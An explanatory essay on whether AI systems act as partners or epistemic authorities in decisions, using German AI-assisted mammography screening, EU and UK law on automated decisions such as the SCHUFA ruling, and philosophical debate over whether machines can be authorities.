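# Machines as partners or as epistemic authorities: who makes the decisive judgement in AI-assisted decisions

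## Recommendation, decision and the two roles a machine can have

AI-assisted decision-making means using an AI system's output to help settle a question. Doctors, lenders, parole boards and ordinary users of chat programs all do this. They can treat the system as a partner, whose contribution they weigh, or as an authority, whose verdict they accept because it is more likely to be right.

In breast cancer screening, a radiologist may read a woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) as normal while an AI system flags an abnormality in the same images. Someone must then decide whether to call her back for further tests. An unnecessary recall would cause her worry and perhaps lead to a biopsy, but if she has cancer, not recalling her would leave it to grow.

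Radiologists in Germany meet this situation regularly. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in the national programme. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used viewing software with AI support. That radiologist first reads the images unaided. If the radiologist judges the scan normal but the software has classed it as highly suspicious, an alert marks the region, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists rejected it slightly more often than they accepted it, in 1,156 examinations against 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Two radiologists read every scan, so the other reader might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

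### The steps of an assisted decision

A decision in breast screening is a series of steps divided between people and the machine. First, radiographers gather evidence by taking four images, two of each breast. The software then makes a prediction by estimating from those images how suspicious the scan is. A recommendation turns that estimate into advice, which requires somebody to choose a threshold above which a scan triggers an alert. The next step is judgement, which means forming a view on whether the finding is real and deserves investigation. In Germany this takes several people, because if either radiologist finds a scan suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference of at least the two readers and a head radiologist. For about half of the accepted alerts, the woman's case ended at this conference. The final step is action, when the woman is recalled for ultrasound, more images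 or a biopsy.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) point out that anyone who chooses an intervention relies on some prediction of what it will change, whether they admit it or not. But the prediction alone does not determine the choice. The same estimated risk may justify a recall in one screening programme and not in another, depending on how each weighs missed cancers against false alarms. Even if both weigh them the same way, a threshold that works in one setting can fail in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study, reports that when British screening services tried Google's mammography system on live cases, the incoming images differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting.

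A workflow can also omit human review, so that a prediction leads directly to action. The German software tags scans as normal if it classes them as highly unsuspicious. These made up 56.7% of the total, and radiologists still read them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in screening without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower.

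The decisive judgement is the one that settles the outcome. It need not be the last judgement made, or a signed one. When a radiologist accepts every alert without checking it, the radiologist still signs the report, but the software's classification determines its content.

Systems that help with decisions differ in what they give the user. Some produce a risk score. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) describes one such system, Mirai, which uses a mammogram to compute a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, and an American clinic that offered an immediate reading to women whose scores were in the top tenth. An image classifier sorts pictures into categories and may mark the relevant region. A chat model can offer a diagnosis, give reasons for it and respond to an objection.

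Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that their users cannot find out how the system arrived at its output. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) attributes this mainly to deep learning models, whose workings non-experts may be unable to understand even when the results are highly reliable. A box around a shadow on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look but not why. A chat model's paragraph of reasons reads more like an explanation, but it is further output from the same system and may not describe how the model produced its first output.

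### Authority, deference and dependence

People have long relied on sources they cannot fully check. A patient believes she has an ulcer because her doctor tells her so, and a passenger believes the turbulence ahead is harmless because the pilot says so. Philosophers who study how people know things through others call the doctor and the pilot epistemic authorities. An epistemic authority is a source that is in a substantially better position than a given person on a given subject and can help that person know about it. The fullest definition in Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022) adds that the person must correctly recognise the source as an authority. The advantage must be substantial, so someone who is right 80% of the time is hardly an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

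This kind of authority holds between particular parties, on a particular subject, for as long as the advantage lasts. The pilot has no such authority about the ulcer, and the doctor loses hers if she one day prescribes 4,000 pills. This authority also differs from the power to give orders, since passengers can obey the pilot's seat-belt sign without believing anything about the weather.

An expert, by contrast, is far more competent in a field than most people, whoever is asking. A person can be an authority without being an expert, or an expert without being an authority. In one of Jäger's examples, a grandmother who teaches a child how fish breathe is an authority for the child but not an expert on fish. A brilliant specialist whom no patient can understand is an expert but not much of an authority for those patients. The difference matters in the screening case because the radiologist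 is already an expert. A system might easily be an authority for a family doctor who seldom sees a mammogram and still lack a large enough advantage over a specialist. Some philosophers would reject the argument at an earlier step. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise at all.

Deference is adopting a source's verdict because it is that source's verdict. A patient who understands her doctor's explanation and finds it convincing has her own reasons for accepting the verdict, and to that extent she is not deferring. The same distinction applies to the accepted alerts in Germany. A radiologist who looks again at the marked region and now sees a mass has used the alert as a pointer, while one who still sees nothing but accepts the alert anyway has deferred. The 1,077 acceptances may include both kinds, and the total does not show how many there were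 of each.

When people defer to someone whose claim they cannot check, they become epistemically dependent, which means they hold a belief on another's word without having the evidence for it or being able to assess that evidence. Much everyday deference only saves effort, since the person could have looked the matter up, but the patient with the ulcer does not have that option. A radiologist using an opaque system is somewhere in between, able to assess the image but not how the system got from the image to its output.

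### The partner model and the authority model

On the partner model, the system contributes evidence, reasons or objections, and the person weighs them to reach the final judgement. The radiologist should treat the alert much like a colleague's remark, and decide after re-examining the marked region, comparing it with earlier scans and considering how often such alerts are false. If the radiologist finds only an ordinary fold of tissue, rejecting the alert is a proper way to use it.

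On the authority model, the person should believe the system as they would an expert, because its verdict is more reliable than their own. The radiologist's main question is then whether the system detects cancers in scans of this kind more reliably than they do. If it does, they should accept that a flagged scan needs investigating even when they look again and see nothing, because a weaker reader's failure to see anything is a poor reason to overrule a stronger one. But the alert only classes the scan as highly suspicious, so they should not treat it as a cancer diagnosis. About four in five of the accepted alerts ended without one.

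Lange defines both ideas more precisely. Under what he calls AI Preemptionism, the output of a recognised authority replaces the user's own reasons for or against a claim. Under his total evidence view, the user weighs the output together with those reasons. These views match the two models closely but not exactly, because the user in Lange's total evidence view still defers by default and holds back only on specific grounds, such as when the system hasn't been validated for that type of scan.

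The two models can lead to different acts only when the radiologist and the system disagree, which is why the case involves a disagreement. Grove and Meehl made this point against clinicians who said that they used formulas and judgement together. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. A defender of the partner model can reply that weighing two verdicts is a way of reaching one decision, but must then explain why the person's weighing should improve on the machine's verdict alone.

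The two models also require different evidence. The authority model requires a comparison of the machine with the person. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which drew on 115,973 mammograms from the British National Health Service, reports that Google's system detected 54.1% of cancers against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read the scan, with slightly more false alarms. The partner model requires a comparison of people who have the system with people who do not. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers and standard double reading 73.8%, with equal rates of false alarms. These figures are averages, and a reader or system with the better average can still be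 wrong about a particular scan.

Both models are ideal types, and the German software mixes them. It acts as a partner when it issues an alert, which comes after the radiologist's own reading and takes effect only if the radiologist agrees. But its "normal" tags appear in the worklist before the reading, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no classification. They may have been deferring somewhat to the software, or the tagged scans may have been easier to read. One system can also play different roles for different people. A head radiologist may treat an alert as a second opinion, while a trainee may take it as the answer. The woman who receives the recall letter has little choice but to believe whoever sent it.

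### Where the two models come from

The case for following the machine is older than computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted how 3,000 Illinois prisoners would fare on parole by counting how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the prisoners. They were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and markedly worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in 1954, and by Grove and Meehl's later account the statistical method equalled or beat the clinician in every one. In their own review of 136 studies, the formula did better in 64, the two were roughly level in 64, and the clinician did better in 8, though in most of those 8 the clinician had more information. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) limits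 the result to problems with few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, where success is measured on average. Screening fits that description well, but a conversation with a chat model about whether to go through with a biopsy does not.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) is an early statement of the partner model. Licklider had logged his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over that work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and evaluated the results, and he gave machines a secondary place in diagnosis. He did not expect this arrangement to last for ever, since machines would probably outdo the brain in the distant future. The medical expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied a store of specialist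 knowledge to a case, instead gave advice as a consultant does. Miller, who helped to build INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh, recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that a physician spent 60 to 90 minutes entering findings and watching the program work towards a diagnosis. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, partly blamed this design for doctors' failure to adopt such systems. Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, agreed that it wasted physicians' powers of observation and left them too little control. The successor program, QMR, kept the knowledge base but changed the program's role, so that a doctor could propose a diagnosis and see which findings it explained, which expected findings were missing and which were worth checking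 next.

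## What makes a judgement the decisive one

A program that is officially an adviser, as QMR was, can still determine what happens if its users always take its advice. Three tests help to identify whose judgement is decisive. The finality test assigns the decisive judgement to whoever performs the act that closes the matter. The difference test assigns it to whoever would have changed the outcome by holding a different view. The capacity test assigns it to whoever had the information, time and standing to depart from the recommendation.

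The tests can give different results for a single scan. Suppose one radiologist reads each mammogram at a clinic. She reads a scan as normal, sees an alert from the software and signs the recall without looking again. She made the final decision, so she passes the finality test. But her own reading had no effect on the outcome, and without the alert there would have been no recall, so by the difference test the software's classification was decisive. The result of the capacity test depends on her working conditions. She had the capacity to decide otherwise if she could reopen the images, had a few minutes to do so and could reject alerts without getting into trouble, but not if her manager allowed ten seconds per alert.

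The difference test comes closest to what it means to settle an outcome. It concerns what would have happened had a person judged differently, so a person can pass it without ever changing a result. A supervisor who agrees with a system a thousand times is still decisive if any objection of hers would have prevailed. In some cases nobody passes. In the German screening programme, a scan goes to the consensus conference if either reader finds it suspicious, so when both do, neither reader's view alone changes whether it goes there. The finality test is the easiest to apply, because a signature leaves a record, but it is the least informative.

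### What a thousand signatures show

Suppose a person signs all 1,000 decisions in a series and notes her own view of each case before she sees the system's output. Her view matches the system's output in 900 cases and differs in 100. In 80 of those 100 cases, the final decision matches the system's output, and in the other 20 it matches her initial view.

The 900 cases where her view matched the system's output provide no evidence about influence, because they would have ended the same way whether she ignored the output or followed it blindly. The outcome shows which one prevailed only in the other 100 cases, where the two differed. The system's output prevailed in 80 of those.

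Her signature is no help, because it appears on the 80 decisions where she gave up her first view as well as on the 20 where she kept it. The share of final decisions that match the system's output is a poor guide too. In her case it is 98%, which looks like rubber-stamping, but people whom the system influences to very different degrees can all arrive at the same figure:

| | First view differed from the system's | Moved to the system's view | Final decisions matching the system | Decisions signed |
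|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the example | 100 | 80 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Someone who never moves | 20 | 0 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Someone who nearly always moves | 500 | 480 | 980 | 1,000 |

Some of the 80 decisions might have changed without the system, because people sometimes change their minds on a second look. A comparison group who reconsidered their first views without seeing any output would show roughly how many. Like the accepted alerts in Germany, the 80 may also include cases of both persuasion and deference, and the output made the difference in both. The rate of four in five may not hold for the other 900 cases, which were probably clearer on the whole, so she might have resisted more often if the system had contradicted her.

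The method works only if the person forms a view before seeing the output. The German alerts meet this condition because each one follows an unaided reading and contradicts it. Radiologists changed their view to match the software's in 48% of these cases. But the software's "normal" tags appear before the reading, so nobody can count how often an independent view would have differed from them.

### When a score is already the decision

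European judges have had to choose between these tests. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that produces scores can try to avoid the rule by arguing that somebody else takes the decision.

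The German credit agency SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the actual decisions.

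In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. It also reasoned that if only the bank's act counted as a decision, OQ would have no way to get an explanation of the logic behind her score. SCHUFA, which produced the score, would not owe her one because it had officially decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not have that information.

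SCHUFA had in effect relied on the finality test, and the court preferred something close to the difference test. The ruling therefore depends on how lenders behave. As a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, a factual finding turned the score into a decision. That finding has the same weakness as the 98% in the example above. Banks might refuse most people with low scores even if they assessed each applicant independently, in which case the score would change fewer outcomes than the refusals suggest. The German court had a better reason for its view, which was that the score normally determines whether and on what terms a lender will deal with someone. If the bank forms no separate opinion, the outcome can depend only on the score.

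The court's reasoning applies beyond credit. DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI* reports that, on the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions. But the comparison holds only where the people who receive the output rely on it as heavily as the banks did. Radiologists who reject more than half of all alerts don't rely on them that much, so the German alert is hard to describe as a decision in SCHUFA's sense.

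### The human involvement that counts in law

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. These provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

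The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, proposed criteria in March 2026 in draft guidance on automated decision-making. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person reviewing a decision should be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to alter it. They should be trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should take into account the data behind the decision. These criteria are nearly the same as the conditions of the capacity test. The draft also includes an element of the difference test, because it says the review should take place when it can actually affect the outcome.

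The criteria apply to every decision about a person, so checking a sample is not enough. In one of the regulator's examples, a clocking-in system reports how many times an employee has been late, and a manager reviews the record and decides to issue a warning. The regulator considers that meaningful involvement, although the manager relies entirely on the machine for the facts. The guidance is not binding law. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

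The same Act has a much looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had the power to stop it but lacked the training or time to assess it. That officer's involvement would probably not meet the ICO's criteria.

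Article 14 of the EU AI Act also concerns capacity, but it applies to the design of the system. Providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, disregarding or reversing their output and stopping them. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A system could meet these requirements even if none of its users ever rejected an output.

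The Article's main application dates have moved because the AI Omnibus postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates this amending law to 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products under EU safety law. The general date was previously 2 August 2026.

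### Rubber stamps, defaults, filters and rules

Rubber-stamping is the clearest case of making the final decision without influencing it. A person who approves every output unread passes the finality test but fails the difference test, because their view could not have changed the outcome. One such reviewer may have time to check and not bother, while another has 500 files to clear in a morning. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records the ICO's view that reviewers need authority to override the system and confidence that they won't be penalised for doing so. If reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions might count as solely automated. Requiring evidence of an assessment is sensible, since a test based on routine agreement alone would also rule out the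 person in the table who never moves.

A default that runs unless someone objects is harder to classify, because it can take effect without any human act. Suppose software drafts recall letters and posts each one after two days unless a radiologist stops it. If nobody opens the file, the software's classification settles the outcome. But if a radiologist reads the scan, agrees and lets the letter go, she passes the difference test, because the outcome would have changed had she disagreed. In both cases, the record shows only that nobody objected. Recording how a person took part, as the ICO advises, would at least distinguish them.

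The timing of the objection also matters. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention, a review that the affected person can request afterwards. A right to ask for a review does not make the original decision a human one. For example, the regulator says a bank's decisions lack meaningful human involvement if it raises customers' credit limits automatically and looks at an individual case only when the customer complains. But under the looser wording for the intelligence services, a two-day window for objections might be enough to make a decision not entirely automated.

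CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, after a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The fine concerned decisions that took effect without a prior human check. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud and permanently removed those with persistently low ratings. The drivers' income from the platform stopped at once. Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), and Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company says its policies include human reviews. Much may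 depend on when those reviews took place and whether the reviewers could prevent a suspension or only lift it.

A system can also settle outcomes by choosing which cases a person sees. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before a recruiter can review the application. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and the software passes on 100. The recruiter may be decisive about each of those 100, and may reject many whom the software rated highly, but she cannot hire any of the other 900. An employer who measured her independence only from the applications she saw would miss nine-tenths of the decisions.

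Breast screening could come to work in the same way. If radiologists stopped reading the scans that the German software tags as normal, the software would be decisive for those scans, which made up more than half of all examinations. In Britain, the 2025 Act would be an obstacle to this change because it restricts solely automated decisions that use health data and have a significant effect. Such decisions require either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or authorises it. The alerts do the opposite of filtering, because they return to the radiologist a scan that she had already judged normal.

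In some cases a person sets a rule in advance and a machine only applies it. The ICO's example is a business that decides which payment cards to accept. The terminal accepts or rejects each card, but the ICO attributes the decision to the human who chose the rule. The difference test gives the same answer, because a different rule would have produced a different result and the terminal makes no assessment of its own. By contrast, when a lettings platform analyses applicants' payment behaviour and landlords' ratings to decide who may rent an expensive property, the ICO says that the system is making a judgement about the person. Designing the system does not count as meaningful human involvement, because it happened long before any particular applicant appeared.

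The owner of the card terminal also acted long before any particular customer appeared, so timing cannot be the whole explanation. The amount of judgement the rule leaves to the machine matters more. A list of accepted cards leaves none. But if a screening director orders a recall for every woman whose risk score exceeds a certain value, the director makes the decisive judgement about how much risk justifies a recall, and the software makes the one about which women exceed that level.

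If a parole board released every prisoner who scored above a fixed total on Burgess's 21 factors, its rule would fall between the card list and the risk score. A human would have written the whole rule, and a clerk could apply it by hand. But applying it would still involve evaluating the prisoner's history, which the ICO's draft treats as a mark of a decision. The best argument for calling the board decisive is that its members could work out from any file what their rule implied, and change the rule if they disliked the result. The director cannot work out how an opaque classifier will label a scan without running it.

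### Deciding to trust the system

A radiologist may read an audit, conclude that the software finds more cancers than she does, and resolve to accept its alerts from then on. She is making a second-order judgement, which concerns whose verdict to rely on rather than what the scan shows. A defender of the authority model can argue that she therefore remains decisive, because the software has only the influence she gave it and she can withdraw it.

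This is true of the policy, but it does not follow for each case. If the person in the 1,000-case example had resolved at the start to follow the system whenever it disagreed with her, she would have followed it in all 100 disagreements. Her resolution would have affected those outcomes, since she would otherwise have followed her own view in at least some of them. But she would have made it without knowing which cases they would be, and from then on her opinion of any one case could not have affected the result. Choosing to trust the system would therefore not have made her decisive in each case, just as choosing an airline does not make a passenger the one who decides how the pilot handles turbulence.

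The second-order judgement has more force when she renews it case by case. She might usually accept alerts but reject them when the image is blurred or when the woman has a type of implant that nobody has tested the software on. She would then have a limited veto over individual outcomes, which she would use only when she had reason to doubt the system, not whenever she disagreed with it. To use it well, she would need to know where the software tends to fail. The capacity test therefore applies to second-order judgements too. She needs performance records, time to consult them and the standing to stop relying on the system.

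Often the radiologist does not make the decisive judgement, because hospital managers choose the software and decide how staff must respond to it. The managers may in turn rely on the manufacturer's figures, in which case their decision to trust the software partly defers to the manufacturer. A radiologist working under their policy can be the last person to act on a scan without having decided what it shows or whether to trust the software.

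The legal rules on consent already provide for second-order judgements. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person can explicitly agree to a solely automated decision about herself. Her agreement can make the process lawful, but the decision still counts as automated, and the company must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result.

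## Whether a machine can be an epistemic authority

A radiologist who decides to accept every alert from the screening software treats it as an epistemic authority. She may have good evidence that it finds more cancers than she does. But some philosophers hold that a machine cannot be an authority, and if they are right, she has mistaken an instrument for an authority. Much of the disagreement comes from competing definitions of authority.

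### What the definitions require

Jäger distinguishes several definitions of epistemic authority. On a subjective definition, a source is an authority for someone who believes it to be in a substantially better position than they are. This helps explain why people follow the sources they do, but it counts any charlatan with a following as an authority, and it allows two people to be authorities for each other on the same question. On an objective definition, the source must actually be in a substantially better position, whatever anyone believes. A recognised authority meets both conditions. Jäger's fullest definition, a hybrid, adds that the source must be able and prepared to help the person reach their goals.

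The definitions classify four imaginary mammography systems differently when the user is a family doctor:

| System | Subjective | Objective | Recognised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable than the doctor, who thinks it is worse | No | Yes | No | No |
| Less reliable than the doctor, who thinks it is better | Yes | No | No | No |
| More reliable, as the doctor believes, but its output is a code she cannot read | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
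| More reliable, as the doctor believes, and she can read its output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even for human experts, it is disputed whether the definition should require recognition. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, objects to the view of Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik that someone has expert authority only if the public regards them as reliable. The first row of the table supports Watson. The doctor would get more scans right if she followed the system, so it seems more natural to say that she has overlooked an authority than that the system isn't one.

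Unlike these definitions, Alvin Goldman's definition of an expert explicitly requires beliefs. As Jäger quotes it, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a field than most people, and must also have a very substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms. A machine without beliefs could not meet this definition. Lange cites Goldman as an example of the belief-based view of authority, which also requires an ability to communicate reasons. He contrasts it with Rico Hauswald's functional view, under which authority depends on being better placed to provide reliable knowledge.

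Goldman's definition also shows why expertise does not depend on who is asking. It compares the expert with most people and with a fixed threshold, and neither changes with the asker. Authority compares two particular parties, so in its objective form it works rather like being taller than someone. Nobody can be an authority for themselves, and if the software is an authority for the radiologist and the radiologist is one for her patient, the software is one for the patient too. That last inference may not hold if authority also requires recognition, because the patient may never have heard of the software.

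Authority also depends on what the person wants from the source. Jäger points out that one source may offer more knowledge and another more understanding. An image classifier could be an authority on whether a scan is suspicious without helping the person understand why.

### The argument for artificial authorities

Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) and Lange both defend the idea that some AI systems are authorities. Their case comes down to four premises:

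1. A source is an epistemic authority for a person on a subject if it is in a substantially better position on that subject and can help the person know about it.
2. A source can be in a better position because it is more reliable, even if it has no beliefs and no intention to communicate.
3. On some questions, some AI systems are substantially more reliable than some of the people who use them.
4. Some of those people can understand the output and use it.

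It follows that some AI systems are authorities for some people. One good example would be enough to establish this, so the many systems that give poor advice do not refute it.

The third premise is plausible for narrow tasks. In the British study, Google's mammography system found more cancers than the first radiologist, and its advantage over a family doctor would probably be much larger. Lange expects few current systems to qualify easily. He asks for sustained accuracy, ongoing reliability checks and a way for users to notice when they should not rely on the output. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close.

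The second premise is the controversial one. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) sets out the usual case against it, which is that an authority must know or understand much more than a novice does, and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat programs, can do neither because they have no beliefs. By Mizrahi's account, Hauswald sees three ways to respond: deny that LLMs are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority. Hauswald chooses the third. On his definition, deferring to an LLM means taking its outputs as indicators of what is true, strong enough for the user to adopt the view they suggest. An output is a suitable indicator if it is reliably related to the truth.

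Lange similarly argues that because AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, a definition that requires beliefs must be wrong. He points out that they give useful advice, outperform people in some areas, find patterns that no human could, and are hard for outsiders to follow. The last point proves little, since an unreliable system can be just as hard to follow. Someone who thinks authorities need beliefs can also reply that people merely talk as if machines had authority, much as they talk of what a clock "says".

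A better defence of the second premise is to ask what a doctor's beliefs do for her patient. If she lost her beliefs but her diagnoses stayed as accurate as before, the patient would lose someone who could explain the diagnosis and answer for it. But if authority is a matter of being more likely to be right, beliefs are not essential to it. Jäger already allows for a "Socratic" authority, who may not know the answer but helps others to understand a topic by introducing new reasons and reordering the ones they have.

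### Understanding, bullshit and accountability

*Experts or Authorities?*, by Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine, disputes the inference from accuracy to superiority. It draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge and expertise by the abilities and character of the knower. On this view, an expert must understand the field and exercise intellectual abilities in it, and they argue that an AI system does neither, however accurate its predictions. According to the University of Zurich's *New Publication*, they allow AI only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. They reserve full authority for a combination of person and system.

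Those who argue for artificial authorities can reply that they do not claim these systems are experts. A grandmother can be an authority for a child without being an expert, and a system might be one for a family doctor without understanding anything. But a lack of understanding has a practical drawback. A radiologist who knows how implants affect an image can recognize that an unusual implant is outside her experience, while a classifier that has processed no such scans may still produce a score that looks like any other. "Weak authority" is a fair name for the authority such a system has, since it covers the answers to a narrow range of questions but not the reasons for them.

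Mizrahi offers two arguments of his own. One is that if LLMs are bullshit machines, they do not deserve epistemic respect. Following Harry Frankfurt, philosophers use "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts only part of the premise. She argues that an LLM bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that suitable guardrails can prevent this.

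Hauswald's response appeared in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective under the title *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is a good one, because a thermometer has no regard for truth either, and its readings are still excellent evidence of the temperature. But users of a chat model lack the reassurance that they get from a person's sincerity. An honest doctor who is unsure will usually admit it, so a patient can reasonably take her confidence as a sign that she has checked. Users can't reasonably take an LLM's confident wording that way, so they need separate evidence that the model is reliable. Biopsies can provide some of that evidence for mammography software.

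Mizrahi's other argument applies to every machine. He argues that LLMs cannot be authorities worthy of respect because they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Others reach similar conclusions about trust and testimony. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, notes that philosophers largely agree that scientists must trust one another when they depend on work they cannot check, and that such trust is possible only between accountable agents. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them.

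Jäger distinguishes between treating what a person says as evidence and accepting it as an assurance, in which the speaker offers to defend the claim if challenged. A machine cannot give an assurance because it cannot take on that burden, but it can supply evidence. Someone who tests an unlabelled thermometer in melting ice and boiling water can believe its readings, although nobody vouches for it. The condition that Sparrow et al. set therefore seems too strict as a claim about belief.

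A family doctor cannot test mammography software herself. She relies on the manufacturer, the researchers who ran the trials and the regulator, and if none of them were accountable for their figures, she would have little reason to believe them. So accountability has more to do with whether anyone can know that a system is an authority than with whether it is one.

### Experts and instruments

A screening clinic uses an X-ray machine and software that classifies its images. The X-ray machine is plainly an instrument, because it produces a picture that the radiologist interprets. The software also interprets the picture, and its interpretation can contradict hers.

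In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the popular analogy between AI and human experts against the philosopher Boisseau, who rejects it. They argue that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert, and that Boisseau's objections do not defeat it. They also argue that AI is unusual in that it might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. In *AI in Science*, Žliobaitė (2026) explains that the boundary between the two has blurred because instruments that learn now make inferences that scientists used to make themselves, though in her view this does not require regarding the instruments as agents in a strong sense.

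How people treat machines is a poor guide to whether machines are epistemic authorities. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people do not usually regard calculators, clocks and maps as authorities in the way they regard clinicians, but that many now grant authority to generative AI. It attributes this partly to anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things, and argues that a chatbot's display of reasoning steps encourages this habit. That would make the chatbot an authority only under the subjective definition. But the paper accepts that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task if people understand well enough what it can and cannot do.

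A definition of authority that drops the belief requirement must still not count every reliable indicator as an authority. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Bell (2026) objects that Hauswald's definition would make a tree's rings an authority on its age. Jäger's hybrid definition works better for this case because it requires an authority to be able and prepared to help. A machine is not prepared in the sense of being willing, but if "prepared" only means set up to answer people's questions, the screening software qualifies and the tree does not. A clock would also qualify, as a very thin kind of authority. The software differs from the clock mainly in that it answers a question that calls for expert judgement, and experts may disagree with its answer.

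Bell would rather avoid the question of what counts as an epistemic authority. He doubts that it has a factual answer, since philosophers devised the category for their own purposes, and he thinks a new definition will not help anyone choose between two systems. He proposes treating AI systems as if they were testifiers (people who tell others things), without claiming that they are. Most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which current systems probably lack.

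The method adapts the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. To find out whether a system deserves deference, one identifies the features that make a human source deserve it, checks that the system has counterparts, and checks that no known difference between the two stops those counterparts from supporting deference. For example, a good track record is a reason to defer to a doctor because it shows that she is likely to be right. A system can have a track record in the same sense, and its lack of beliefs does not make the record less informative. A doctor's sincerity has no counterpart in the software, so a reason for deference that rests on sincerity does not apply to the system.

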